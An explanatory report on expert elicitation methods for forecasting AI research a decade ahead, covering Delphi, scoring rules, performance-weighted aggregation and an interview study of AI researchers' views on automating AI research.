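# Expert foresight methods for forecasting AI research ten years ahead

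## What an expert foresight exercise asks and how it is built

Foresight is an organised process in which experts explore how their field may develop, usually to help a government, funding body or research organisation decide what to do now. The organisers may interview experts individually, hold a meeting, send questionnaires, or ask for probabilities that someone will later check. Expert elicitation means any formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements. Foresight exercises are common. Popper (2008), in *How are foresight methods selected?*, analysed 886 from a collection of nearly 2,000.

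### Predictions, dates and priorities

An exercise on the next decade of AI research can ask experts what will happen, when it will happen, and what deserves money and effort. Many exercises ask all three questions at once, which makes it easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

If a panel names "checking the reasoning of AI systems" as the most important research problem of the next ten years, it is recommending a research priority, not predicting that anyone will solve the problem. Some members may have ranked it high because they expect little progress without new funding. Events in 2036 will show whether a forecast for that year was right, but they won't settle the ranking in the same way. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) separated factual statements from value judgements on similar grounds. He left open whether the two differ in principle, but thought the practical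 differences were very large, since value judgements tend to be vaguer and to rest on less evidence.

Official users of foresight want both kinds of answer. The UK Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), lists suggesting new research areas and supporting investment decisions among its purposes. A single questionnaire can also collect both kinds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions the study of AI forecasting should address, and the experts rated each question from 1 to 5 for importance and again for feasibility. The importance ratings are mostly value judgements, while the feasibility ratings include a prediction about what researchers would achieve if they tried.

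Forecast dates can also be ambiguous. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

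Some guides present foresight as an alternative to forecasting. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) describes most forecasting models as projections of past trends that become less reliable as the world changes, and OECD's *Futures and foresight* criticises linear projection on similar grounds. The contrast fits trend models better than expert probabilities, because an expert can give a 20% chance to an event that would break completely with the trend.

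### Why ask experts, and why ten years

Where good data exist, there is a strong case for forecasting without experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, note that human judgement compares poorly with statistical models using the same data, and recommend expert opinion only where such models are impractical. AI has a few data series regular enough to extrapolate. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this case as an exception among AI forecasts.

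Most questions about research have no such trend line to extend. Nobody has a table showing how often a field solves its central problem within ten years of naming it, and historical analogies help little with something unprecedented, such as a machine with general human ability. Khodyakov (2023) says that expert consensus is often used in place of empirical evidence when there is none. But Dalkey, who placed the inputs to a decision on a scale from knowledge through opinion to speculation, judged much long-range forecasting to be "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse". Rowe and Wright add that expertise seems more useful for assessing the present state of a field than for predicting how it will change.

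The ten-year horizon comes from planning. *The Futures Toolkit* tells civil servants to look 10 or 20 years ahead or more, beyond the next policy cycle and the next election. *Foresight in governments*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, covers exercises that look at least ten years ahead. According to *Thinking Ten Years Ahead to Benefit Today*, the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, has published a Ten-Year Forecast since 1978. *The New Leadership Literacies* explains that the institute uses ten years because that is beyond a client's current strategy but still close enough to be believable.

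These reasons concern budgets and audiences rather than how far ahead experts can see, and in AI they may favor a horizon well beyond what experts can foresee. Sarma and colleagues count four leading laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. A ten-year forecast made then had to cover a great many such releases.

### Choosing experts and writing questions

Popper divides an exercise into five phases: scoping, recruitment, the generation of ideas and judgements, action on the results, and renewal. Scoping sets the time horizon and the breadth of the subject. In an example from *The Futures Toolkit*, a team must choose whether to study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If it chooses the car, it will probably miss changes in how people travel without one.

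Organisers next recruit a panel. Rowe and Wright suggest between 5 and 20 experts with differing specialities, though they admit that no firm rule governs the number. A panel made up only of machine-learning researchers may know the algorithms very well but overlook chip supply or regulation. Some of the experts invited will not take part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 stayed to rate the questions. Dalkey observed that organisers probably never pick small advisory groups at random from all the available experts, so a panel's answer represents the view of the field only by luck.

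Then somebody has to write the questions. Rowe and Wright want them long enough to define the subject, short enough to take in, and free of emotive words; wording alone can move AI researchers' median dates by decades. A date question needs a milestone, meaning a described achievement, and first drafts of milestones are usually too loose. Take "AI can do research on its own." One expert will think of a single good paper, another of a year's output from a laboratory. It is unclear whether a system qualifies if a person chose its topic. Resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true, remove such doubts if the organisers fix them in advance. An invented rewriting might run:

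> By 31 December 2036, one AI system completes at least 10 of 20 machine-learning research projects in a public test. An organisation with no financial stake in the system's developer runs the test and publishes the results. Each project would take three experienced researchers about six months. The system receives a research question and a fixed computing budget, and nobody helps it after that. A project counts as complete if two of three reviewers, who are not told who wrote the paper, judge it fit for a leading conference. If nobody has published such a result by the deadline, the answer is no.

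Two people who disagree about the nature of research could still agree on whether this had happened. But Sarma and colleagues point out that resolution criteria narrow the target and so make it easier to reach, which probably makes dates on forecasting platforms earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions. The last rule in the invented version could make the date later. If a company had a system with the ability in 2034 but nobody had run the test, the question would still resolve "no".

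### Two ways of asking for a date

An organiser can ask about a milestone, "By what year is it 50% likely?" or "How likely is it by 2036?" *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) already listed both forms. Let F(t) be an expert's probability that the milestone will have happened by the end of year t. The answer to the 50% question is the year at which F(t) reaches 0.5, and the answer to the fixed-year question is F(2036).

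A perfectly consistent expert would use the same probability curve to name the year by which a milestone is 50% likely and to estimate its chance by a fixed year, but neither answer determines the other. Two experts may both name 2040 as their 50% year while one gives the milestone a 45% chance by 2036 and the other gives it 5%. That difference matters to a funder whose budget ends in 2036. An expert who thinks it 60% likely that the milestone will never happen has no 50% year, but can still give it a 30% chance by 2036.

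Asking for several points on the curve gives a fuller picture, but the order of the questions matters. Rowe and Wright warn that an expert who states a median first tends to anchor on it and place the early and late dates too close to it. They also recommend asking for the probability that the event will *not* happen, to check that the two probabilities add up to one.

### The classic Delphi procedure

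After the experts answer, the organisers decide what they may learn about one another's views. In an ordinary meeting, experts hear all the views and see who is senior or confident, and the person who talks most can sway the group even if others know more. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Rowe and Wright define it by four features: anonymity, several rounds, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's answer.

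In the open first round of the classic form, panellists list the issues they think matter, and the facilitator merges these into a structured questionnaire. In the second round, panellists give numerical answers, such as dates. The facilitator returns the median (the middle answer) and the lower and upper quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. Panellists may then revise their answers. Anyone whose answer lies outside the quartiles may have to give reasons, again anonymously. The facilitator circulates these reasons and, in Dalkey's version, also collects counter-arguments. The rounds continue until the answers change little. Many organisers simplify this by writing all the questions themselves, stopping after a round or two of revision, and asking for a single 50% date without reasons.

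According to Khodyakov, RAND developed Delphi to obtain a reliable expert consensus, but the procedure does not require unanimity. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that it made no particular attempt to produce unanimity and that a spread of opinion in the final round was the normal outcome. Rowe and Wright think it a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus on people who have good reasons to disagree. Organisers therefore have to decide how much agreement counts as a consensus. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) observe that studies typically declare consensus at an arbitrary threshold, such as 70 or 80% agreement, and pay little attention to the reasoning behind the votes. They also note that the facilitator's summaries shape what panellists learn of each other's arguments, an influence that anonymity does not remove.

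### An invented example

Seven imaginary experts each give the year by which they think the research milestone above, without its 2036 deadline, has a 50% chance of being reached. They then see the group's median and quartiles, read the reasons of the two outliers, A and G, and answer again.

| Expert | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2031 |
| B | 2031 | 2033 |
| C | 2034 | 2034 |
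| D | 2036 | 2035 |
| E | 2040 | 2038 |
| F | 2048 | 2042 |
| G | 2065 | 2055 |
| **Median** | 2036 | 2035 |
| **Lower and upper quartiles** | 2031 and 2048 | 2033 and 2042 |

With seven answers in order, the median is the fourth. The quartiles here are the second and sixth, the middle answers of the lower three and the upper three (statisticians have several conventions for small groups). The interquartile range, which is the distance between the quartiles, shrinks from 17 years to 9.

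The mean of the first-round answers is about 2040, four years later than the median, mostly because of G's answer. If G had written 2165, the mean would have risen to about 2055 and the median would have stayed at 2036. This is why organisers usually aggregate dates (combine them into one answer) by taking the median. Rowe and Wright would count every expert equally, because weighting them differently requires a record of past accuracy, which rarely exists, and experts' ratings of their own competence are an unreliable substitute.

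Someone reading the table in 2026 could not tell whether the second round improved the forecast, because the narrowing is the same whenever the milestone arrives. If it arrives in 2045, the second round increased the median's error from 9 years to 10, and its interquartile range misses the true date, which the first round's range contained. If it arrives in 2034, the second round reduced the median's error from 2 years to 1.

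Dalkey attributed the convergence of experts' answers to social pressure, fresh thought about the problem, and information gained from the feedback, but he could not say how much each contributed. Social pressure has no connection with the truth, and experts can feel it even when they see only an anonymous median. He concluded that, for questions nobody can yet check, an exercise shows only that opinions converge. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, went much further and called the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

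The median is guaranteed to be at least as close to the true date as half of the individual answers, as Dalkey set out in 1969. If the true date is later than the median, for example, every answer earlier than the median is further off. But this is as true after one round as after two.

### Publishing and scoring

A published median is hard to interpret without the exact question, the date the experts answered, how many were invited and how many took part, and the quartiles. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. Any single figure for the group would have hidden this disagreement, which was the most useful part of the result. Dalkey, who favoured Delphi, conceded that systematic procedures lend results "an air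 of objectivity" that may be spurious.

When the deadline comes, organisers can score a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Suppose an expert gives the invented milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2036. If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. For N questions, with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ, the score is the average:

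Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Squaring the error rewards experts for stating the probability they believe. An expert who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p equals q. The 50% question has a weakness under this formula. If an expert names 2036 as the 50% year and the organisers score that as a probability of 0.5 by 2036, the score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then.

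Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Measuring this takes many questions. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful, though. If 30% of the milestones on a list are reached, a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a funder tell which milestones are more likely. That person's Brier score would be 0.21, and a forecaster who could separate the likely milestones from the unlikely ones would beat it.

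It may not be possible to score a ten-year forecast made at the end of 2026 until the end of 2036. Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record of forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, so nobody can judge their calibration on it. Organisers who want evidence sooner have to add questions with earlier deadlines, but a good record on those is only indirect evidence of how well the same experts forecast ten years ahead.

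## Experiments on whether structured group judgement is more accurate

A panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate, so a test of Delphi needs questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Most such tests come from outside AI. Dalkey and Helmer described an early trial of the method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). In 1968 Dalkey and other RAND researchers began a series of experiments on Delphi's accuracy.

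### The RAND experiments

The researchers paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them. They worked in groups of 11 to 30 and gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions.

After the students saw the first-round median and quartiles and answered again, the group median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. Dalkey reported this as an improvement in 64% of the medians that changed, which amounts to 40% of all the questions. The gains in accuracy were small, and much less striking than the narrowing in the spread of answers.

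Another experiment compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by each method. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion consensus on 7. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. In a further experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in twos and threes. The feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four, while the discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

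The strongest result for Delphi came from real forecasts. In a study by Campbell that Dalkey describes, graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could work as they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then asked the teams to discuss a few of the indices face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in 7 of 9 cases but improved the other groups' answers in 6 of 9.

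Dalkey also asked some students for their own quartiles instead of a single estimate. The group distribution he built from these was on average three times as wide as the spread of people's single best guesses. If an AI survey asks each expert only for the year by which a milestone is 50% likely, the quartiles across experts measure their disagreement but leave out each expert's own uncertainty.

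### What the reviews found

Woudenberg reviewed 14 studies in 1991 and found only a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured groups, according to *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010). *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (Häder, 1996) quotes Woudenberg's conclusion that accuracy depends largely on other things, such as the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. Woudenberg also doubted that a second Delphi panel would give similar answers to the first. Dalkey's evidence on this was more encouraging, since the medians of his student groups agreed more closely as the groups grew.

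Rowe and Wright were more favourable to Delphi. They found 16 studies that compared it with a simple average of judgements from people who had not interacted, often by comparing a panel's last round with its first. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two and about the same in two. But only five of the 12 reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave weaker or conditional support. In one, by Jolson and Rossow, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field but less accurate on questions outside it.

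Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings, one in which it was less accurate, two ties, and one study that favoured each method on different tasks. This tally depends on what counts as accuracy. In one of the five studies favouring Delphi, groups chose equipment for a crew stranded on the Moon, and their answers were judged against the opinion of NASA's experts, which Woudenberg doubted was correct. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced the count to three to one in Delphi's favour, with two ties.

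Such a tally counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and Rowe and Wright concede that the differences are not always large. Their original review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, such as the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, discuss their estimates, and then estimate privately again.

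Graefe and Armstrong later compared four methods by assigning 227 students to 44 groups, each of which estimated ten percentages using an ordinary meeting, a nominal group, Delphi or a prediction market. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts whose value depends on the right answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. The experiment found no significant overall difference in accuracy, although eight specialists in these methods had ranked ordinary meetings last beforehand. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, while markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates, but nominal groups and markets improved little on that average.

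The participants liked the meetings and nominal groups better than the computer-based methods. An organiser who needs a ministry or research community to act on the result might reasonably give up a small gain in accuracy for a process people accept.

Together, these studies give good reason to collect several independent estimates before holding a meeting. There is less reason to add Delphi rounds to a simple average, because the typical gain is small and depends on the panel. For example, in two Delphi exercises run by Häder, panels of 20 and 32 people estimated the results of population surveys, and error fell in about 63% of 58 tasks. But in 22 of the tasks, the true value lay outside the 10th to 90th percentile range of the final answers.

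### Information and conformity

A panellist who sees only that the median is 2038 has learned where the others stand and nothing about why.

In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three groups of forecasters. One group answered again without feedback, another saw the group's average, and the third saw other people's reasons but no average. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move toward the truth. The other participants made larger changes, with no such tendency. Rowe and Wright concluded that people change their opinions more to conform than in response to information, but that information leads to more useful changes. They therefore recommend circulating every panellist's reasons, because people who give the same date may have different reasons for it.

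Other experiments complicate this advice. When Dalkey circulated reasons from students whose answers lay outside the quartiles, accuracy did not improve. The students may have had no useful reasons to share on questions such as the number of telephones in Africa. In two studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, control groups that answered repeatedly without feedback did at least as well as groups that received it. Some of Delphi's gains may therefore come from reconsidering the question rather than from feedback.

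Dalkey measured how much students changed their answers between rounds and compared this with their distance from the median and from the correct answer. Both distances affected the changes, but distance from the median had a much stronger effect. He concluded that the groups had converged too much, because accuracy had not improved in proportion to the loss of spread. *Identification of Response Options to Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining*, a Delphi study in Ghana, cites later work by Bolger and Wright that also found that social pressure was a strong cause of opinion change in anonymous panels.

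Conformity can still make a group more accurate if the less accurate members are the ones who conform. For example, three experts might give dates that average 2034 and refuse to change them, while three others give dates that average 2046. The group's mean is then 2040. If the second three move halfway to that mean, their average becomes 2043 and the group's mean becomes 2038.5. This reduces the error from 7 years to 5.5 if the milestone arrives in 2033, but increases it from 8 years to 9.5 if the milestone arrives in 2048.

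In experiments by Dalkey and by Rowe and Wright, participants who kept their initial answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them, so revision usually made the group more accurate. AI researchers who don't revise their forecasts may be the best informed, or their reputation or company may depend on the date they predicted.

### Why averaging helps and when it fails

A simple average performs well for a mathematical reason. Let t be the true value, xᵢ the answer of expert i, and m the mean of the n answers. Each expert's error is the expert's distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

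xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over the experts:

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(m − t) × (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)

The last term is zero, because distances above and below the mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the identity:

(m − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the experts' mean forecast equals their average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the experts' average squared error. For example, if four experts forecast a milestone for 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2052, their mean forecast is 2040.

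| Expert's date | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error if it happens in 2038 | Squared error if it happens in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 64 | 36 | 16 |
| 2036 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 2040 | 0 | 4 | 144 |
| 2052 | 144 | 196 | 576 |
| **Average** | 56 | 60 | 200 |

If the milestone arrives in 2038, the mean's squared error is 60 − 56 = 4, so the mean is two years off, because errors on both sides of the truth mostly cancel. If it arrives in 2028, every expert's forecast was too late. The mean's squared error is then 200 − 56 = 144, so the mean is 12 years off, and two of the four experts did better. The spread is 56 in both cases, so nobody could have used it beforehand to tell whether the mean would be accurate.

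Adding more experts would not remove an error they all share. If each answer contains the same shared error b, plus an independent individual error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of n answers is b² + σ²/n. With b and σ both equal to 10 years, it is 200 for one expert, 110 for ten and 101 for a hundred, and it never falls below 100. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so a large survey of them may remove the individual errors and leave almost all of the shared one. Dalkey's groups became more accurate as they grew, up to the largest size he tried, but their errors were still larger than independent individual mistakes would have produced.

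The identity also explains how a second Delphi round can make the panellists more accurate on average without making their mean more accurate. If all four experts move halfway to their mean of 2040, their dates become 2036, 2038, 2040 and 2046. With a true date of 2038, their average squared error drops from 60 to 18. This drop comes entirely from their spread, which falls from 56 to 14, while the mean is still two years off.

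The identity applies to means, including averaged probabilities, but not to medians, which organisers usually prefer for dates. If three forecasters give an event 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens, their average Brier score is 0.31. The average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and the difference of 0.06 is the spread (variance) of the three forecasts.

### Weighting experts in Cooke's classical model

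An organiser who knew which experts were better could improve on an average that weights everyone equally. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which averaging only the most expert participants' judgements improved accuracy when an external measure identified those participants, but not when the researchers relied on participants' own confidence.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which tests experts on seed questions whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts answer these along with the questions of real interest. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis to check against the seed answers. For each quantity, experts typically give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth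 perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two resulting scores, one for calibration and one for information.

The calibration score depends on how often the truth falls into each of the four ranges that the three values mark off. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four ranges. With N questions, observed shares sⱼ and expected shares pⱼ, the test statistic is:

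2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

The score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. An expert whose counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because someone who says that a milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2150 is probably right but of little use to a planner. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, and the organisers then scale the weights to add up to one. If the well-calibrated expert has an information score of 1 and the overconfident expert has 2, their products are 0.97 and 0.0002, so the first expert gets more than 99.9% of the weight even without a cutoff.

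In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. These were professional studies in which clients had paid for expert advice.

The weights look very successful on the seed questions themselves. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the weights beat equal weights in 32 of the same 33 studies. An earlier comparison by Cooke and Goossens found the same in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to the earlier figure. Cooke and Goossens judged the combinations by the product of calibration and information, the quantity that the weights reward, and they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. The second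 objection also applies to Colson and Cooke's figure, which is also in-sample.

A fair test would judge the weights on questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke say this is rarely possible with the target questions, whose answers may stay unknown for years. Researchers instead set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) recounts how various authors have tried this since the Delft group published its data in 2008. In one elicitation, about whether two species of Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie, the weighted combination lost some of its advantage on the held-back questions but still beat equal weights.

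The dispute continues partly because there are so few seed questions. If an organiser has ten and holds back five for testing, each expert's weight is based on only five answers and so varies a good deal by chance. Holding back fewer leaves too few questions to test the weights, and researchers have not agreed on the best split. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued that even ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.

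Weighting may still help identify experts whose answers are very poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and the advantage of weighting became clearer when the panel included unreliable ones. A carefully chosen human panel is probably more like the panel of strong models, which favours equal weights unless the organisers have many good seed questions.

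### The IDEA protocol

Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, recommend the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) alongside Delphi to reduce group biases such as forced consensus. Experts first study the question alone and record a private estimate. They then see one another's estimates and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question with a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

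Discussion can expose a misunderstanding that a Delphi summary would hide. If two experts notice that they have read a loosely worded milestone differently, their forecast dates may justifiably move closer together once they agree on what it means.

Nominal groups follow almost the same steps as IDEA, so tests of them are relevant to IDEA too. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which nominal groups did better than Delphi, three that found no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. Organisers therefore have little reason to expect talking to produce more accurate forecasts than written exchange. IDEA's private second estimate is easier to defend, because panellists don't have to announce in front of a senior colleague whether they have changed their minds.

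### From laboratory questions to ten-year forecasts

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts that somebody already knew or quantities that became known soon afterwards. Dalkey thought almanac questions were a fair substitute for forecasts because people use partial knowledge to estimate both. He cited experiments on short-range predictions in which groups behaved in much the same way, but added that controlled studies should confirm this. Graefe and Armstrong, however, cite evidence from Wright and Ayton that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions do not carry over to forecasting.

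Two of the studies Rowe and Wright reviewed give further reason for caution. Brockhoff's Delphi groups did better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would occur but not of whether it would. Forecasting an AI milestone involves both questions, since the milestone may never arrive. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems in which Delphi and prediction markets performed equally well.

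Laboratory experiments may also underestimate Delphi's accuracy. Most participants were students who saw only averages and had no stake in the answer, whereas real experts can exchange reasons based on years of work. However, experts who meet in person also know whose judgement to trust on which subject, and Delphi's anonymity prevents them from using that knowledge.

In AI, good seed questions for Cooke's method soon go out of date. An organiser could ask how next month's models will score on a programming test, and could soon check the answers. But doing well on such questions shows that an expert understands current systems and the current pace of progress. If a new training method changes that pace two years later, the weights will still favour the experts who understood the old pace. More general questions, about the cost of computing or the number of researchers, stay useful for longer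 but have less to do with the forecast.

Experts' errors on AI seed questions also tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can push the results of ten programming and mathematics tests above nearly everyone's range at once, and the standard calibration score would treat this as ten separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of dependence. For estimating an average, ten results with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of results would be equivalent to only two independent ones, so an organiser could not get the equivalent of ten independent tests by adding more benchmarks from the same month.

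## In-depth interviews with AI researchers

In an in-depth interview, an expert can say that a question is the wrong one to ask, whereas a Delphi panellist or survey respondent answers the questions an organiser has written. Most of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions, called an interview guide, but may also ask for reasons or follow up an unexpected answer.

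In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger held in-depth interviews with 25 researchers about whether AI systems would take over the work of AI research, and what would follow. They published the results in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

### From invitations to counts

The team invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed to be interviewed. Seven participants had written papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, and the team found eight more through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts or earlier participants, whom the interviewer asked to recommend people with different views (snowball sampling). This helps to collect a range of informed opinion, but the group does not represent the field as a whole, because most participants were already interested in the subject. One of them,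 a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers even think about it.

Seven participants worked at frontier companies, which the study defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another four had left such companies. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The interview guide had 14 core questions about how AI might speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks and remedies. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, which allowed about three or four minutes per question. Participants could skip questions and check their quotations before publication. Software transcribed the recordings, and the team removed names.

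The next step is coding, which is labelling passages by theme. Field read the transcripts, tagged recurring ideas and grouped the tags into broader themes. For the counts in the study's charts, the team gave the transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to choose each participant's position from a short list or mark it as unclear. Field coded the themes alone, so the study lacks a check used in many others, in which two people code the same transcripts separately and report how often they agree.

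Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 participants described a similar path to automated research, meaning that the coder recognised that path in 17 transcripts. The other eight may have disagreed or spent the interview on something else. Similarly, 11 participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit on progress, but the other 14 didn't necessarily think it was plentiful.

Field and colleagues give different counts in their abstract and their results. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve the strongest research systems for internal use. In the results, 20 participants had a clear view on whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The 17 may include some of the mixed answers, but Field and colleagues don't explain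 the difference. They also list concentration of power among the most frequent concerns in the abstract, although they found it in only six transcripts, compared with 18 for the worry that automated research would amplify other risks.

Even if those 20 people had been a random sample, ten of them holding a view would be compatible with anywhere from about 27% to 73% of researchers holding it (a 95% confidence interval). Small samples are much better for discovering that a view exists than for estimating how common it is. If one researcher in ten holds a view, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. With eight interviewees, it is 57%.

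### The path to automated research

Seventeen participants described a path in which coding tools first speed up researchers but still need human supervision. AI systems then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally carry out complete research cycles by themselves. One researcher at a frontier company reasoned that a model that is very good at coding is already most of the way to being good at machine-learning research.

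The division into stages is partly the paper's own. It illustrates both of the first two stages with quotes from the same researcher, who each time describes a coding tool that would make them several times faster. Two people could agree on this path and still disagree about which stage a given system had reached.

Participants disagreed more about whether AI would need new ideas to match human researchers' work. According to a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), 12 of 21 expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI reached that level. Frontier-company staff mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

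Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and running experiments, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is judging ideas, since a model can already produce any number of them. A PhD student said judging might stay hard because most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experienced scientists struggle to pick those out in advance. If a survey asked when AI would "generate original research ideas", a system that produced thousands of ideas but couldn't identify which to test might count as a success.

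Participants suggested three reasons why company and university researchers disagreed: company staff had watched their own systems exceed expectations, people who believed in the technology were more likely to join the companies, and the companies had investors to impress. The first is a reason to give company researchers' views more weight, but if the second is right, their agreement with one another is much weaker evidence. The interviews cannot show which explanation matters most, but because opinion varied with employer, a different mix of employers would have produced different totals.

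On the release of research-capable models, the reasons are more informative than the ten-to-four split.

| Why companies would keep them internal | Transcripts | Why companies would release them | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To preserve a lead over competitors | 12 | To earn revenue and satisfy investors | 10 |
| To save scarce computing power for research | 10 | Because governments would intervene | 7 |
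| To stop the capability spreading | 6 | Because of business model or culture | 6 |
| | | Because outside customers could find more uses | 4 |
| | | Because secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

One participant expected companies to keep their strongest model internal and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, which would satisfy investors without giving competitors the original. This answer would not have fit a questionnaire that offered only "internal" or "public".

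### The path compared with late 2026

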